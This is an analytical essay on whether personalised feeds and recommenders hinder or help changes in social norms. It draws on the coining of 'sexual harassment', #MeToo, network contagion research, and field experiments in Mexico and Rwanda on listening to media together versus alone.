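Lin Farley, a journalist, taught a course there on women and work. There was little to read on the subject, so in the autumn of 1974 she had asked her students to talk about their own jobs. Every one of them had already quit or lost a job because of men's behaviour, as Farley told WNYC Studios decades later. When Wood arrived with her story, the women on the staff recognised it too. Karen Sauvigné, who worked with Farley, recalled that "none of us had ever told anyone before."

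Accounts differ on when the phrase "sexual harassment" appeared. Milano and Prunkl trace it to the discussions in Farley's seminar. Baker dates it to spring 1975, when Farley, Sauvigné and Susan Meyer were preparing publicity for a public meeting. Their press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975), contains one of the earliest printed uses. In both accounts, the women compared their experiences before they had a name for them.

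The "speak-out" in Ithaca, New York, on 4 May 1975 drew 275 women, about twenty of whom testified. The transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), records how comparison changed what they noticed. Farley mentioned two men then in the headlines, a psychiatrist and a family court judge, who had used their positions to exploit women sexually. She said that before her group began looking for patterns, she would probably have thought of each as one nasty man. Connie Korbel, who worked with Wood, said that she could not remember ever having a job without sexual harassment, and that she had become aware of this only since Farley got up to speak.

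Women who had left their jobs could also explain why more briefly to friends and family because, as Blakemore notes in an article for History.com, what the man had done now had a name. The term took longer to spread more widely. Men tore down Farley's posters in factories all over town, though the workers there talked about little else that week, and women took both sides. WFAE's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017) credits *New York Times* coverage of Farley's testimony to a city commission in April 1975 with taking the term beyond academic and feminist circles. Baker dates the first national coverage to August, when the *Times* reported on the speak-out.

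Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on whether sexual harassment was sex discrimination, and five held that it was not. Judges treated it as a personal, isolated problem. Three of the six women who had sued were African-American, and Baker argues that their familiarity with race discrimination helped them see the harassment as discrimination too. Appeal courts began to reverse the early rulings in 1977. After a second speak-out that October and a cover story in *Ms.* magazine, a Massachusetts group that ran a helpline received many calls.

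### What a personalised setting would have changed

Milano and Prunkl suggest that coming together in this way could be harder in fragmented surroundings, because people lack a shared context. Wood's case supports them only in part. She and Farley's students had kept quiet out of shame and fear of making a scene, not because software had kept them apart. A class discussion was enough to end the silence, because nearly every woman in the room had experienced the same thing.

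A feed might even have helped at the start. Because a recommender can match people with posts without using labels, it might have shown Wood the stories of women like her before she thought of approaching a university office. The greater difference would probably have come later. A poster on a factory wall or a newspaper article could reach managers, husbands, judges and women who had never thought about the issue. A feed that ranked posts by predicted interest would have shown them mainly to the women most likely to respond. Millions of women might have learned the term while the men who ran their workplaces and heard their lawsuits did not. This is conjecture, and anger could have changed the outcome, since posts that provoke furious replies may spread widely under engagement-based ranking.

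### Adverts that women did not see

Fragmentation does more damage when a harm leaves its victims nothing to remember. Milano and Prunkl cite a 2015 experiment by Amit Datta and colleagues, who found that setting the gender to "female" on Google's ad settings page led to fewer adverts for highly paid jobs. A woman could hardly have noticed this from her own screen. She already had the concept of sex discrimination, but she had no evidence that it applied to her.

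Researchers, not patients, also discovered that an American health-care algorithm assigned black patients a lower health risk than equally ill white patients. They came across the disparity during routine statistical checks on data from a large hospital. The algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were, and black patients had used less care because they had poorer access to it. The patients did not know that an algorithm was scoring them.

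Conversation might not have been enough. Suppose an advert for a well-paid job reaches 6 in 100 men and 1 in 100 women, and five men and five women meet to compare what they have seen. The chance that none of them has seen the advert is 0.94⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 70 per cent. A researcher who checked a thousand men and a thousand women would expect to find about 60 men and 10 women who had seen it. A frank class discussion can reveal something that has happened to nearly everyone in the room, but detecting a difference in rates usually takes data on many people.

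Profiling can also produce groups that have no name. Milano and Prunkl point out that Facebook's news feed sorts users into fine-grained, machine-generated categories that often match no familiar social group. The women in Ithaca could meet as women, but people whom a system treats worse because they click on similar things would not know whom to invite to a meeting.

### Shelter, mass media and posts that travel

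Milano and Prunkl grant that fragmentation can be useful, since anonymity lets people explore an idea without fear of the consequences. The Ithaca speak-out offered some of this protection. No press attended, the organisers photographed only the prepared speakers and the back of the audience, and they offered to switch off the tape recorder for anyone who used the open microphone. Sunstein defends "enclaves" of like-minded people for a similar reason, provided that their members do not cut themselves off from competing views for long. Online groups can also provide this protection. According to Milano and Prunkl, it has never been easier for members of marginalised groups to contact their peers and share experiences, as #MeToo later showed on a vast scale.

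Mass media did not reliably help people compare their experiences. Men harassed women at work throughout the era of three television networks, and the shared experiences those networks supplied did not produce a term for it. In *Whose Republic?*, a review of Sunstein's book, Chander (2002) argues that the experiences Sunstein prizes were mainly those of the majority. Minorities got a "Daily Them", in which people like them rarely appeared, and usually in grossly distorted form. Chander thinks the internet gives them a fuller sense of citizenship by countering this.

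Chander's objection weakens Sunstein's case for common experience more than it weakens the argument about fragmentation. A viewer who never saw a family like hers on the evening news knew that other viewers weren't seeing one either. She could point to the omission, and anyone with a television could check whether she was right.

Other critics doubted that common experience was shrinking. Michael Schudson, a historian of the news media, replied to Sunstein in the *Boston Review* that much common experience comes from everyday life and may even be growing. In the same magazine, the sociologist Ronald Jacobs observed that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45 per cent of the internet audience in March 2001 and worked much like general-interest newspapers. The largest platforms now reach far more people, but two people who open the same app may see different content, so a platform's popularity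 is no longer evidence that its users have seen the same things.

How far personalisation prevents comparison depends on what is personalised. A social network post usually has its own link, so a reader can forward or quote it, and other people's comments appear underneath. People outside its intended audience may well come across it too, although how often depends on how much feeds overlap. An advert is harder to compare because it often disappears when the page reloads. A price or risk score is harder still to judge, because it means little to the person who receives it unless she knows what others got. An AI assistant's reply falls somewhere between, since its reader can copy it but cannot tell whether someone else who asked the same question got the same answer.

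The argument is strongest for personalised adverts, prices and scores. The norms most at risk are those about how companies and institutions should treat people, because breaches can go unseen. Fragmentation should matter less for norms about smoking, dress or weddings, which people follow or break in front of one another.

### Civic governance and community-curated feeds

Regulators have responded to targeted advertising partly by monitoring it more closely. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, has used avatars posing as children to see which adverts a child would be shown. Milano and colleagues call this approach the monitoring model, in which each user deals only with a central monitor. They object that ideas of what is harmful change as public awareness grows, so a platform or regulator that set the categories of harm by itself could hold back social progress. A list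 drawn up in 1970, for instance, could not have included sexual harassment under that name.

Milano and colleagues' alternative, the civic model, gives users access to parts of one another's personal contexts and to the workings of the monitor. Teachers and financial advisers could then complain on other people's behalf again. Milano and colleagues suggest four ways to move towards this model and accept that none would be enough alone. Regulators could require advertisers to use only broad categories, require them to include some people outside the target group, limit the share of adverts that each platform targets, or ban targeting altogether. If targeting were banned, however, advertisers might place adverts beside personalised articles instead.

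The remaining suggestion is to rebuild a public forum with new tools. The Markup, an investigative news organisation, launched the Citizen Browser project, which planned to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a custom browser so that researchers could see which adverts platforms served to different groups. Facebook moved to shut the project down, citing privacy.

The civic model raises a privacy problem, since people who could see a neighbour's adverts might learn of a pregnancy or a debt. Publishing statistics for whole groups would avoid this. Such statistics would have exposed the difference in job adverts, but would miss any group that nobody had thought to list. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, which has since become law, called for public, searchable repositories of adverts with information about the groups that received them. Milano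 and Prunkl would extend these repositories to other social media content, so that outsiders could audit what platforms show to different audiences.

Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) collect proposals for feeds in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, and note that nobody has seriously attempted such platforms beyond small experiments. One proposal is communal feed curation, in which a community designs a feed around its shared values and publishes it with a mission statement, and outsiders can subscribe. If every subscriber received the same posts, they would know what the others were seeing, but not what people outside the feed were seeing. A hundred such feeds might leave a society with a hundred separate forums.

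The daily algorithm ballot that Cheng and colleagues propose would cover more people. Users in a region would vote each morning on what to favour, and a public banner would announce the result, perhaps 30 per cent more local news and 20 per cent fewer viral posts. Everyone's feed would be adjusted to match until the next day. Cheng and colleagues expect problems with low turnout and rigged votes. Even with high turnout and a fair vote, neighbours would share a rule for ranking posts but might not see the same posts.

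Another of their ideas addresses fragmentation more directly, although they present it mainly as a way for users to manage their own habits. The platform would summarise what each user had viewed and show her topics that were prominent for other people but missing from her feed. A version for job adverts could show a woman which ones men were getting.

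## The argument that personalisation helps people who challenge norms

Personalised recommendation can show the same things to strangers who have something in common, even if it shows neighbours different things. For someone who privately objects to a local rule, this may matter more than sharing fewer experiences with her neighbours. They may not have the same doubts, or may not admit to them, but a recommender that matches profiles can show her many people in other towns who have already broken the rule. New norms often develop first among sympathisers, and recommenders have made sympathisers much easier to find.

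### Why dissent often starts among like-minded people

For the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the ideal was a single arena of public debate, open in principle to everyone, and its later division into many arenas was a decline. Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, objected that people do not become equals by agreeing to talk as if they were. She noted that in mixed-sex meetings men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, and speak for longer. With only one arena, members of subordinate groups would have to work out what they wanted "under the supervision of dominant groups".

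Fraser uses the term "subaltern counterpublics" for the parallel arenas where such groups develop their own accounts of their identities, interests and needs. Her main example is American feminism in the late twentieth century, which had its own journals, bookshops, publishers, film distributors, research centres and festivals. Fraser credits women in this counterpublic with inventing terms such as "sexism", "the double shift" and "sexual harassment".

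Sunstein, who is better known for warning against like-minded groups, also sees value in them. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) argues that in mixed groups high-status people speak first and carry more weight, while others hold back because they lack confidence or fear retribution. When the quieter people talk among themselves, which he calls enclave deliberation, they can develop positions that general debate would have suppressed. He thinks this may have made many social movements possible, from environmentalism to religious conservatism. A society without enclaves would be less prone to extremism, but he fears it would be stiflingly uniform.

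Sunstein doubts that enclaves can change a society unless their members eventually come into contact with other people. Fraser holds that a counterpublic is by definition not an enclave, since its members withdraw to regroup and then address wider audiences. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, a review of research on separate discussions among marginalised people, likewise treats these discussions as one stage in a larger conversation. On a social media platform, the members of a group may want to address outsiders, but whether outsiders see their posts depends on the ranking formula.

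### Why people need to see several others act

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances spread news better than close friends do, because they link circles that would otherwise have no contact. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accept this for job openings and infectious diseases, where one contact is usually enough. But they argue that costly, risky or controversial behaviour usually spreads by "complex contagion", meaning that a person adopts it only after contact with at least two people who already have.

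"Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties" gives four reasons why people may wait for several others to act before joining in. Joining a strike makes little sense until others have joined. People doubt a surprising claim until they have heard it from more than one source. A protest or a daring haircut seems more acceptable once several friends have gone ahead. Excitement also builds when people gather.

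The number of different people matters here, not the number of encounters. If a disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading at each contact, ten contacts with the same carrier give a 65 per cent chance of infection (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But ten encounters with the same rebel may have no effect. By this reasoning, a feed that shows a woman ten videos by one popular critic of wedding customs does much less for her than a feed that shows her one video from each of ten critics.

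Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each joined an anonymous online community and received a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too. In the other half, Centola rewired the links at random but kept each person's number of buddies the same. He then prompted one person in each network to join a health forum open only to participants. Whenever someone joined, that person's buddies received an email about it.

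Centola ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each. On average, 53.77 per cent of people in the clustered networks joined, against 38.26 per cent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to join after a second buddy had done so than after one, and a third raised the likelihood a little more. The buddies were strangers who could not write to one another, which supports the argument for recommenders. The experiment shows that strangers can make an unfamiliar activity seem worthwhile, but because joining a free forum carries no social penalty, it does not show that they can give people the courage to risk disapproval.

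Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, found the same kind of reinforcement outside the laboratory. In their nationwide marketing experiment, some people had one friend who was encouraged to share a mobile data coupon, and others had two. The signals from two friends amplified each other.

But clustering is not always an advantage, even when reinforcement matters. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who have a low probability of adopting a behaviour until they meet enough different adopters, and a higher one afterwards. Clustered links provide more reinforcement but waste contacts on people who have already adopted, while random links reach more new people. In most cases, the behaviour spread at least as far in random networks. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering,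 it spread farther in clustered networks by a 5 per cent margin in only 22 per cent of the combinations tested.

Clustering helped most when almost nobody adopted without reinforcement and almost everybody did with it. The first condition fits serious norms, which few people defy alone, but it seems unlikely that nearly everyone defies one after seeing two or three others do so. Clustering also mattered more often when adopters influenced others only briefly, as may happen in a feed where new posts soon bury old ones.

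Women in the 1970s needed a class, a bookshop or a public meeting to find sympathisers, but a recommender can show several to someone who knows none within minutes. The influence of these strangers is less certain. Centola and Macy note that people want more confirmation when a story comes from a socially distant person. Ten strangers who skipped their cousins' weddings might convince a woman that skipping one is reasonable, but her aunts, whose expectations hold the norm in place, would still be angry.

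Centola is not optimistic about platforms, and has warned that if current trends continue, people may lose touch with shared norms and complex ideas that need reinforcement to survive. In Undark's *Spread of Behavior Five Questions for Damon Centola*, he explains that viral material often travels fast because it is easy and familiar.

### #MeToo

The activist Tarana Burke began using the phrase "me too" about ten years before it became famous. She wanted young women of colour who had survived sexual assault to know that they were not alone, and she meant the phrase to pass from survivor to survivor. On 15 October 2017, after dozens of women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of harassment or assault, the actress Alyssa Milano asked people with similar experiences to write the words on social media, to give people, in her words, "a sense of the magnitude of the problem". The women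 in Lin Farley's seminar had learned how common the problem was by speaking in turn.

According to CBS News' *#MeToo reaches 85 countries with 1.7M tweets*, 4.7 million Facebook users produced more than 12 million posts, comments and reactions in less than 24 hours. Twitter soon counted at least 1,000 tweets with the #MeToo hashtag in each of 85 countries.

Facebook also reported that 45 per cent of its American users had friends who had posted the phrase. Much of the movement therefore spread through existing ties, as the theory of complex contagion would predict. This makes #MeToo weaker evidence that profiling helps than it first appears. A woman's Facebook friends might include her brother, her old schoolmates and her manager, and a system that matched people by interests would probably not have shown her post to all of them. Engagement-based ranking presumably helped, but nobody has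 published a comparison with an unranked feed.

The movement had measurable effects on behaviour. In eight countries with figures for 2010 to 2017, victims reported only 15 per cent of sexual assaults to the police, compared with 35 per cent of other assaults. Levy and Mattsson (2024), in *The Effects of Social Movements*, gathered quarterly police figures from 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. They classed a country's movement as strong if Google searches for it in October 2017 were above the group's median, and weak otherwise. They then estimated

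effect = (change in sex crimes − change in other crimes, strong countries) − (the same difference, weak countries).

Better policing in general would raise reports of both kinds of crime, so its effect would cancel out within the brackets. The effect of a worldwide event that changed only sex crimes would cancel out when one bracket is subtracted from the other.

Reports of sex crimes rose by 13 per cent relative to other crimes in countries with strong movements, and by 2 per cent in those with weak ones. The main estimate is that the movement increased reports by 10 per cent over its first six months, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Weighting countries by population gives a similar and more precise figure. In a later version of the paper, Levy and Mattsson (2025) rely mainly on comparing sex crimes with other crimes. They again find a rise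 of about 10 per cent, and report that it lasted until their data ended, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

Victims became more willing to report sexual crimes after #MeToo began in October 2017. In American cities, reports rose even for crimes committed before the movement. Surveys suggest this was because people came to see sexual misconduct as more widespread and particular acts as more serious. Levy and Mattsson found no sign that stigma had fallen or that victims expected more of the authorities. Arrests for sexual assault in the United States also rose, and the movement's effects were similar across racial and income groups.

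The study's design limits what it can show about personalisation. The movements were not randomly assigned, and countries with strong ones tended to be richer and to have more English speakers. The weak movements also grew, so the cleanest comparison covers only six months. Most importantly, Levy and Mattsson cannot separate the effect of stories people shared online from that of newspaper investigations or the fall of famous men. In the United States, more than 200 prominent men lost positions of power within a year. In South Korea, the movement took off only in January 2018, after the prosecutor Seo Ji-hyeon described her experience on live television. The figures show that a fast, loosely organised movement can change a difficult personal decision, but they do not show how much a recommender contributed.

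### Users who boost and users who build

Some people try to get recommenders to show content they support to a wider audience. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believed the platform was suppressing them.

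Fedorova and colleagues show how a system could bury such books without anybody intending it. Their model has a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system cannot learn every rating, so it keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose 90 readers each give a popular novel a rating of 1, and four other readers each give a niche novel the same rating. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the group's size, or about 9.5 and 2. If the system drops every pattern with a strength of 3 or less, it learns nothing about the four readers and recommends the popular novel to them.

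Suppose ten of the 90 also rate the niche novel at 0.9, out of solidarity. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.3, so the system keeps it and recommends the niche novel to the four people who wanted it. The ten still get the popular novel because they rated it higher. If they exaggerated their ratings too much, the system would start to misclassify them as niche readers. A company that measures success by engagement also gains, because the protesters click more.

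Fedorova and colleagues also tried the idea on data from Goodreads, a book-reviewing site. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books and found that it mostly offered popular titles to readers with unusual tastes. They then altered the data so that 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added books by ten little-known authors. Recommendations improved markedly for readers who already had a taste for such books, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, few campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers, and one with that much support would hardly need the tactic. Because the main benefit went to readers who already had a taste for the books, boosting of this kind helps a minority find its own literature but does less to put that literature in front of people who would dislike it.

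Communities can also write the recommendation rules themselves. Since 2023, the microblogging platform Bluesky has let any user build a feed that others can subscribe to. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 people who run such feeds and two developers of tools for building them, and analysed 88,302 feeds. Some creators just want to deliver content, while others see themselves as hosts. One host lets anyone add a post to the feed by replying to the post with a keyword. Another features only people with few followers, so that established accounts do not crowd out newcomers.

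Most of these feeds select posts by keyword and do not profile their readers, so subscribers to the same feed see much the same posts. They are therefore closer to Fraser's feminist journals than to TikTok. Most are also tiny. Using likes as a stand-in for subscriptions, Zhou and colleagues found that the median feed had three subscribers and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The creators are unpaid, some pay for their own servers, and many of the feeds discussed in the interviews concern hobbies, fandoms or professions. A counterpublic could use such feeds, but there is little evidence so far that one has used them to change a norm.

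### Lost reach, opponents and weak organisation

Fraser observed that subordinate groups usually lack equal access to the media because media owners are private and run them for profit. Feminists could respond by starting their own presses and bookshops, but campaigners who depend on a feed do not own their means of reaching people. If a company changes its ranking formula, a campaigner's audience may shrink without her knowing why. Zhou and colleagues found that even on Bluesky, the company holds data on users' behaviour that feed creators cannot match.

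Opponents of a new norm get the same help as its supporters. Fraser concedes that some counterpublics are explicitly anti-democratic, and Sunstein's examples of enclaves include the rise of Nazism. A recommender that connects people who doubt a norm will also connect people who want to keep it, and several friends who uphold a custom can reinforce one another as easily as several who break it. *From activism to polarization*, a 2025 study of #MeToo on Twitter, found that conservatives' partisan references rose sharply whether the culprit was a liberal or a conservative, while liberals' references to conservatives followed cases with conservative culprits. If both sides gain equally from personalisation, it may speed up arguments about norms without making the norms easier to change.

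The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raises a different worry in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington needed months of logistical work, and many of them had already spent years working together. By the end they had both a crowd and an organisation that could make decisions under pressure. Protesters can now use social media to fill a square within days, but they may have no trusted way to choose representatives or change tactics when the authorities respond. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze.

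Her argument applies most clearly to movements that must bargain with a government. Each victim can decide to report a crime to the police without a negotiator, which may be why the effect of #MeToo lasted although the movement had no central leadership. A campaign to change how employers handle complaints would need people who could negotiate with employers for years.

### Reaching people outside the cluster

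Many norms cannot change within a cluster of sympathisers alone, because the people who enforce them are outside it. The woman who has found ten like-minded strangers still has to face her aunts. Centola and Macy argue that one link between two groups can spread news but not risky behaviour. For the aunts to reconsider, several people they know would have to skip weddings, and the aunts would have to find out. Centola and Macy call several such ties between groups a wide bridge. Formal models can estimate when a new norm spreads from a cluster across a wide bridge and when it stays inside the cluster.

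#MeToo had wide bridges because so many people saw the phrase from friends and on the news. It may also have influenced people who did not start out sympathetic. A study of American technology firms by Michael Mueller and Taco Reus, which Copenhagen Business School's *Can #MeToo Change Executives' Views on Gender Equality?* summarises, found that before the movement, firms employed fewer women in senior management if their chief executives came from more male-dominated cultures. Afterwards those executives increased the share of women more than their peers did, and the change persisted through 2024. The study does not say where the executives encountered the movement.

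## Does norm change depend on publicly shared exposure?

The woman who has stopped going to family weddings needs her aunts to change too. Suppose a recommender shows each aunt, on her own phone, the video most likely to persuade her. If private persuasion is enough to change a norm, it hardly matters that the aunts saw different videos and never discussed them. But an aunt who keeps up the custom because she expects the others to be offended may be fully persuaded and still say nothing. Critics and defenders of personalisation make different predictions here, and several field experiments provide evidence on which side is right.

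### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a pedestrian who doesn't notice a red light, crosses against it and causes a traffic jam. The motorists all knew what the light showed, but they needed her to know it too. Shared exposure is a much weaker condition than common knowledge. A hundred thousand people may watch the same video on the same evening without any of them knowing that someone else in their street has seen it.

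The difference matters when people are willing to act only in company. Suppose a woman is thinking of speaking out against a neighbour who beats his wife. Say that she gains 1 if others back her and loses 2 if nobody does, and let *p* be the chance that they will. Speaking out is worthwhile if

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 > 0, which means *p* > 2/3.

A private message may strengthen her convictions. If it cuts her loss from standing alone to 0.5, she needs only *p* > 1/3. But the message gives her no reason to think *p* has risen, because she does not know whether anyone else received it. A public announcement can raise *p* as well. Her neighbours are making the same calculation, so when she sees them listening, she has reason to expect more of them to speak, and they have reason to expect the same of her.

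The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that much public ceremony creates common knowledge. When each person wants to take part in something only if others do, a group needs common knowledge to act together. Festival organisers during the French Revolution favoured circular layouts, in which people can see one another paying attention. Chwe uses the same idea to explain why beer and internet companies advertise so heavily during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that many others are watching. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* quotes his view that even narrowly self-interested people must form common knowledge to solve such coordination problems, so a taste for ritual need not be irrational.

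Laboratory work supports part of this. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment in which people chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had told both or each had found out separately, even if they knew that their partner also knew the payoffs. However, participants risked only small sums of money, not a neighbour's anger.

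Clustered social ties matter for common knowledge as well as for the reinforcement that Centola measured. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) concludes that people whose contacts know one another are better placed to succeed at tasks that require common knowledge. A recommender can introduce someone to ten sympathetic strangers, but unless the strangers notice one another, each may think no one else is listening.

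### The loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana

The closest thing to a direct comparison of broadcasting and personalised delivery took place in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, where violence against women was widespread. For *How Does Media Influence Social Norms*, Arias (2018) worked with UNESCO's office in Mexico and a regional organisation on an audio soap opera of four 15-minute episodes. In it, a young couple fall in love and start a family, and the husband gradually turns from caring to violent. The writers presented the rejection of violence as both the right view and the one people in Quialana already held.

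The town hall had a loudspeaker, previously used for occasional announcements. Slopes blocked its sound in part of the village, so it could be heard at some houses but not at others the same distance away. Arias used this accidental variation to create four groups.

- Within the loudspeaker's reach, randomly chosen households received an invitation to listen together in the cafeteria next to the town hall.
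- Other households within reach could hear the same broadcast from home.
- Outside its reach, randomly chosen households received the soap opera on a CD.
- The remaining households outside its reach received nothing.

Fieldworkers tried to make the CD feel private. They hid any sign that they were visiting other homes, called it a pilot, and hinted that the household was getting something exclusive. All of these households played the CD. Only about one in four of the households invited to the cafeteria went, although some people listened from just outside and reportedly many more listened from home. Arias therefore compared people by what the team had offered them, whether or not they accepted. Everything happened on one Saturday, and over the next few days interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households, about a third of the village's homes.

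The table gives each group's difference from the people who received nothing, adjusted for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary, and the last three are in percentage points. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Invited to listen together | Loudspeaker only | Private CD |
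|---|---|---|---|
| Says that violence against women happens often in Quialana | +0.29 | +0.42† | −0.10 |
| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem | +0.63† | +0.43† | −0.14 |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| Would teach a child that housework is equally men's job | +9 | +3 | −6 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | +14† | +10 | −4 |
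| Signed a petition for a support group | +16† | +1 | −3 |

Hearing the drama on CD had no reliable effect on any outcome, and five of the six estimates are slightly opposite to the expected direction. The same hour of drama, played in public, changed what people thought their neighbours believed, but the loudspeaker alone had little effect on the petition or on views about housework. Changing those seems to have required the invitation, which told people explicitly that others would be listening too. The organisers prevented discussion during the broadcast, but the invitation may have prompted conversations afterwards, and Arias cannot separate the effect of talking from that of greater certainty about who had heard what.

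People invited to the cafeteria broadcast were also 0.42 standard deviations more pessimistic about the next generation of men than those who got the CD. The gap between them and people who heard nothing was about half as large and not statistically reliable. Arias suggests that listeners may have learned together how common violence was, from a story that gave them no practical way to act. Or they may have foreseen that more women would speak out and that some men would react violently. If the first explanation is right, the broadcast strengthened people's belief that others disapproved of violence but made them less hopeful that others would stop. Since a social norm depends on both kinds of expectation, publicity could partly undermine the change it is meant to produce.

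### How far a CD resembles a feed

Most studies of media and norms cannot distinguish whether a message worked by persuading individuals or by showing them that others were listening, because broadcasts do both at once. Arias kept the story, the village and the weekend the same and varied whether people could know that their neighbours had heard it. A household that hears the story on a CD it believes to be exclusive is in much the same position as someone reading an AI assistant's answer, or watching a video that the platform seems to have picked for her alone. An experiment that changes one user's feed at a time could not detect the effect of knowing that others have seen the same thing, since it leaves everybody else's exposure unchanged.

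But Arias did not randomise the most important comparison. CDs and invitations were assigned at random, while whether people could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills. The two areas looked alike in census data, and the results held when Arias compared only homes within 300 metres of the town hall, but their residents may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The outcomes are also mostly answers to an interviewer. People who knew that the whole village had heard the programme may have learned what they were now supposed to say, without any change in how men behaved at home. Arias replies that a change in what people feel able to say is already a change in the norm. That is fair, but it would not necessarily mean that fewer men hit their wives.

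The finding of "no effect" for the CD is also imprecise. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on signing the petition runs from a decrease of 19 percentage points to an increase of 13, so a sample of this size could have missed a moderate positive effect from a private message.

The parallel with personalisation fails in other respects. Every household heard the same CD, whereas a recommender would show each person the version it predicted was most likely to persuade her, and would have months to do so. Comments and like counts also show users of a feed that other people have seen a post, even if users cannot tell whether any of those people live nearby, so a post is more public than the CD and less public than the loudspeaker. A village loudspeaker reaches the people whose opinions affect a listener's daily life. A national television audience consists mostly of strangers,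 so the old broadcasters whom Sunstein misses may never have had the effect that the loudspeaker had in Quialana. Arias also suggests that private persuasion may work better on less sensitive subjects, where people have less to fear from their neighbours.

Chwe drew a firmer conclusion. In a comment published by the Stanford research centre CASBS, he used the soap opera to explain his book *Rational Ritual*. He wrote that the soap opera seemed to work only when each person knew that other people had heard it.

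### Group listening in Rwanda

An earlier radio experiment suggests that a programme can change a norm without persuading anybody of its message. In 2004, ten years after the Rwandan radio station RTLM helped to prepare the genocide of the Tutsi, the organisation LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera about two feuding communities and a young couple who defy them. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, matched 12 Rwandan communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults gathered once a month for a year to listen to four 20-minute episodes over drinks, as people there usually listen to the radio.

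*Musekeweya* taught its listeners almost none of the lessons its writers had built into the plot. After a year, listeners held much the same beliefs as the other group about how mass violence starts and whether bystanders share the blame, and they were less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But their sense of how people should behave did change. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of advising her children to marry within their own group, a year of the programme would have lowered that chance to about 40 per cent. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should voice disagreement and talk about traumatic experiences.

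They also behaved differently in front of one another. In private interviews, both groups agreed that there was mistrust in their community. When interviewers raised the subject among neighbours, 39 per cent of the control groups' comments flatly denied it, compared with 7 per cent in the *Musekeweya* groups. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each community a portable stereo and cassettes and quietly noted how people decided to share them. In the control communities, someone usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority, and everybody agreed. At least one person objected in five of the six *Musekeweya* communities, compared with one of the six control communities.

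Many of these people had lived through the genocide and had firm ideas about what had caused it, which may be why the soap opera did not change those ideas. Paluck's division between beliefs and norms is not always clear. For example, she counts whether it is naive to trust people as a question about norms, but it sounds very much like a question about personal opinion.

The Rwanda experiment does not show that listening together was necessary, because both groups listened together. Paluck thinks the programme's effect cannot be separated from the effect of listening in company. People who listen alone learn what the programme recommends, while people who listen in a group also learn that the others have heard it and see how they react. Arias's CD group provides part of the missing comparison, but nobody in the Rwanda experiment spent a year listening alone.

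### Rulings that everyone hears about

A public event can change perceived norms even if each person reads about it alone. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Before the ruling, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck recruited more than 1,600 people and, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes, had them read an article about the case. Some read that the court would probably rule in favour, and others that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for gay marriage, according to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), and their own attitudes became more favourable too.

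Outside the experiment, Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. They report in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) that people saw more support for gay marriage among Americans after the ruling. Personal opinions did not change, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, by members of Paluck's research group. This part of the study had no comparison group, since the whole country heard the news. But a general drift in opinion would be an odd explanation for the change in perceptions, because people's own views stayed the same.

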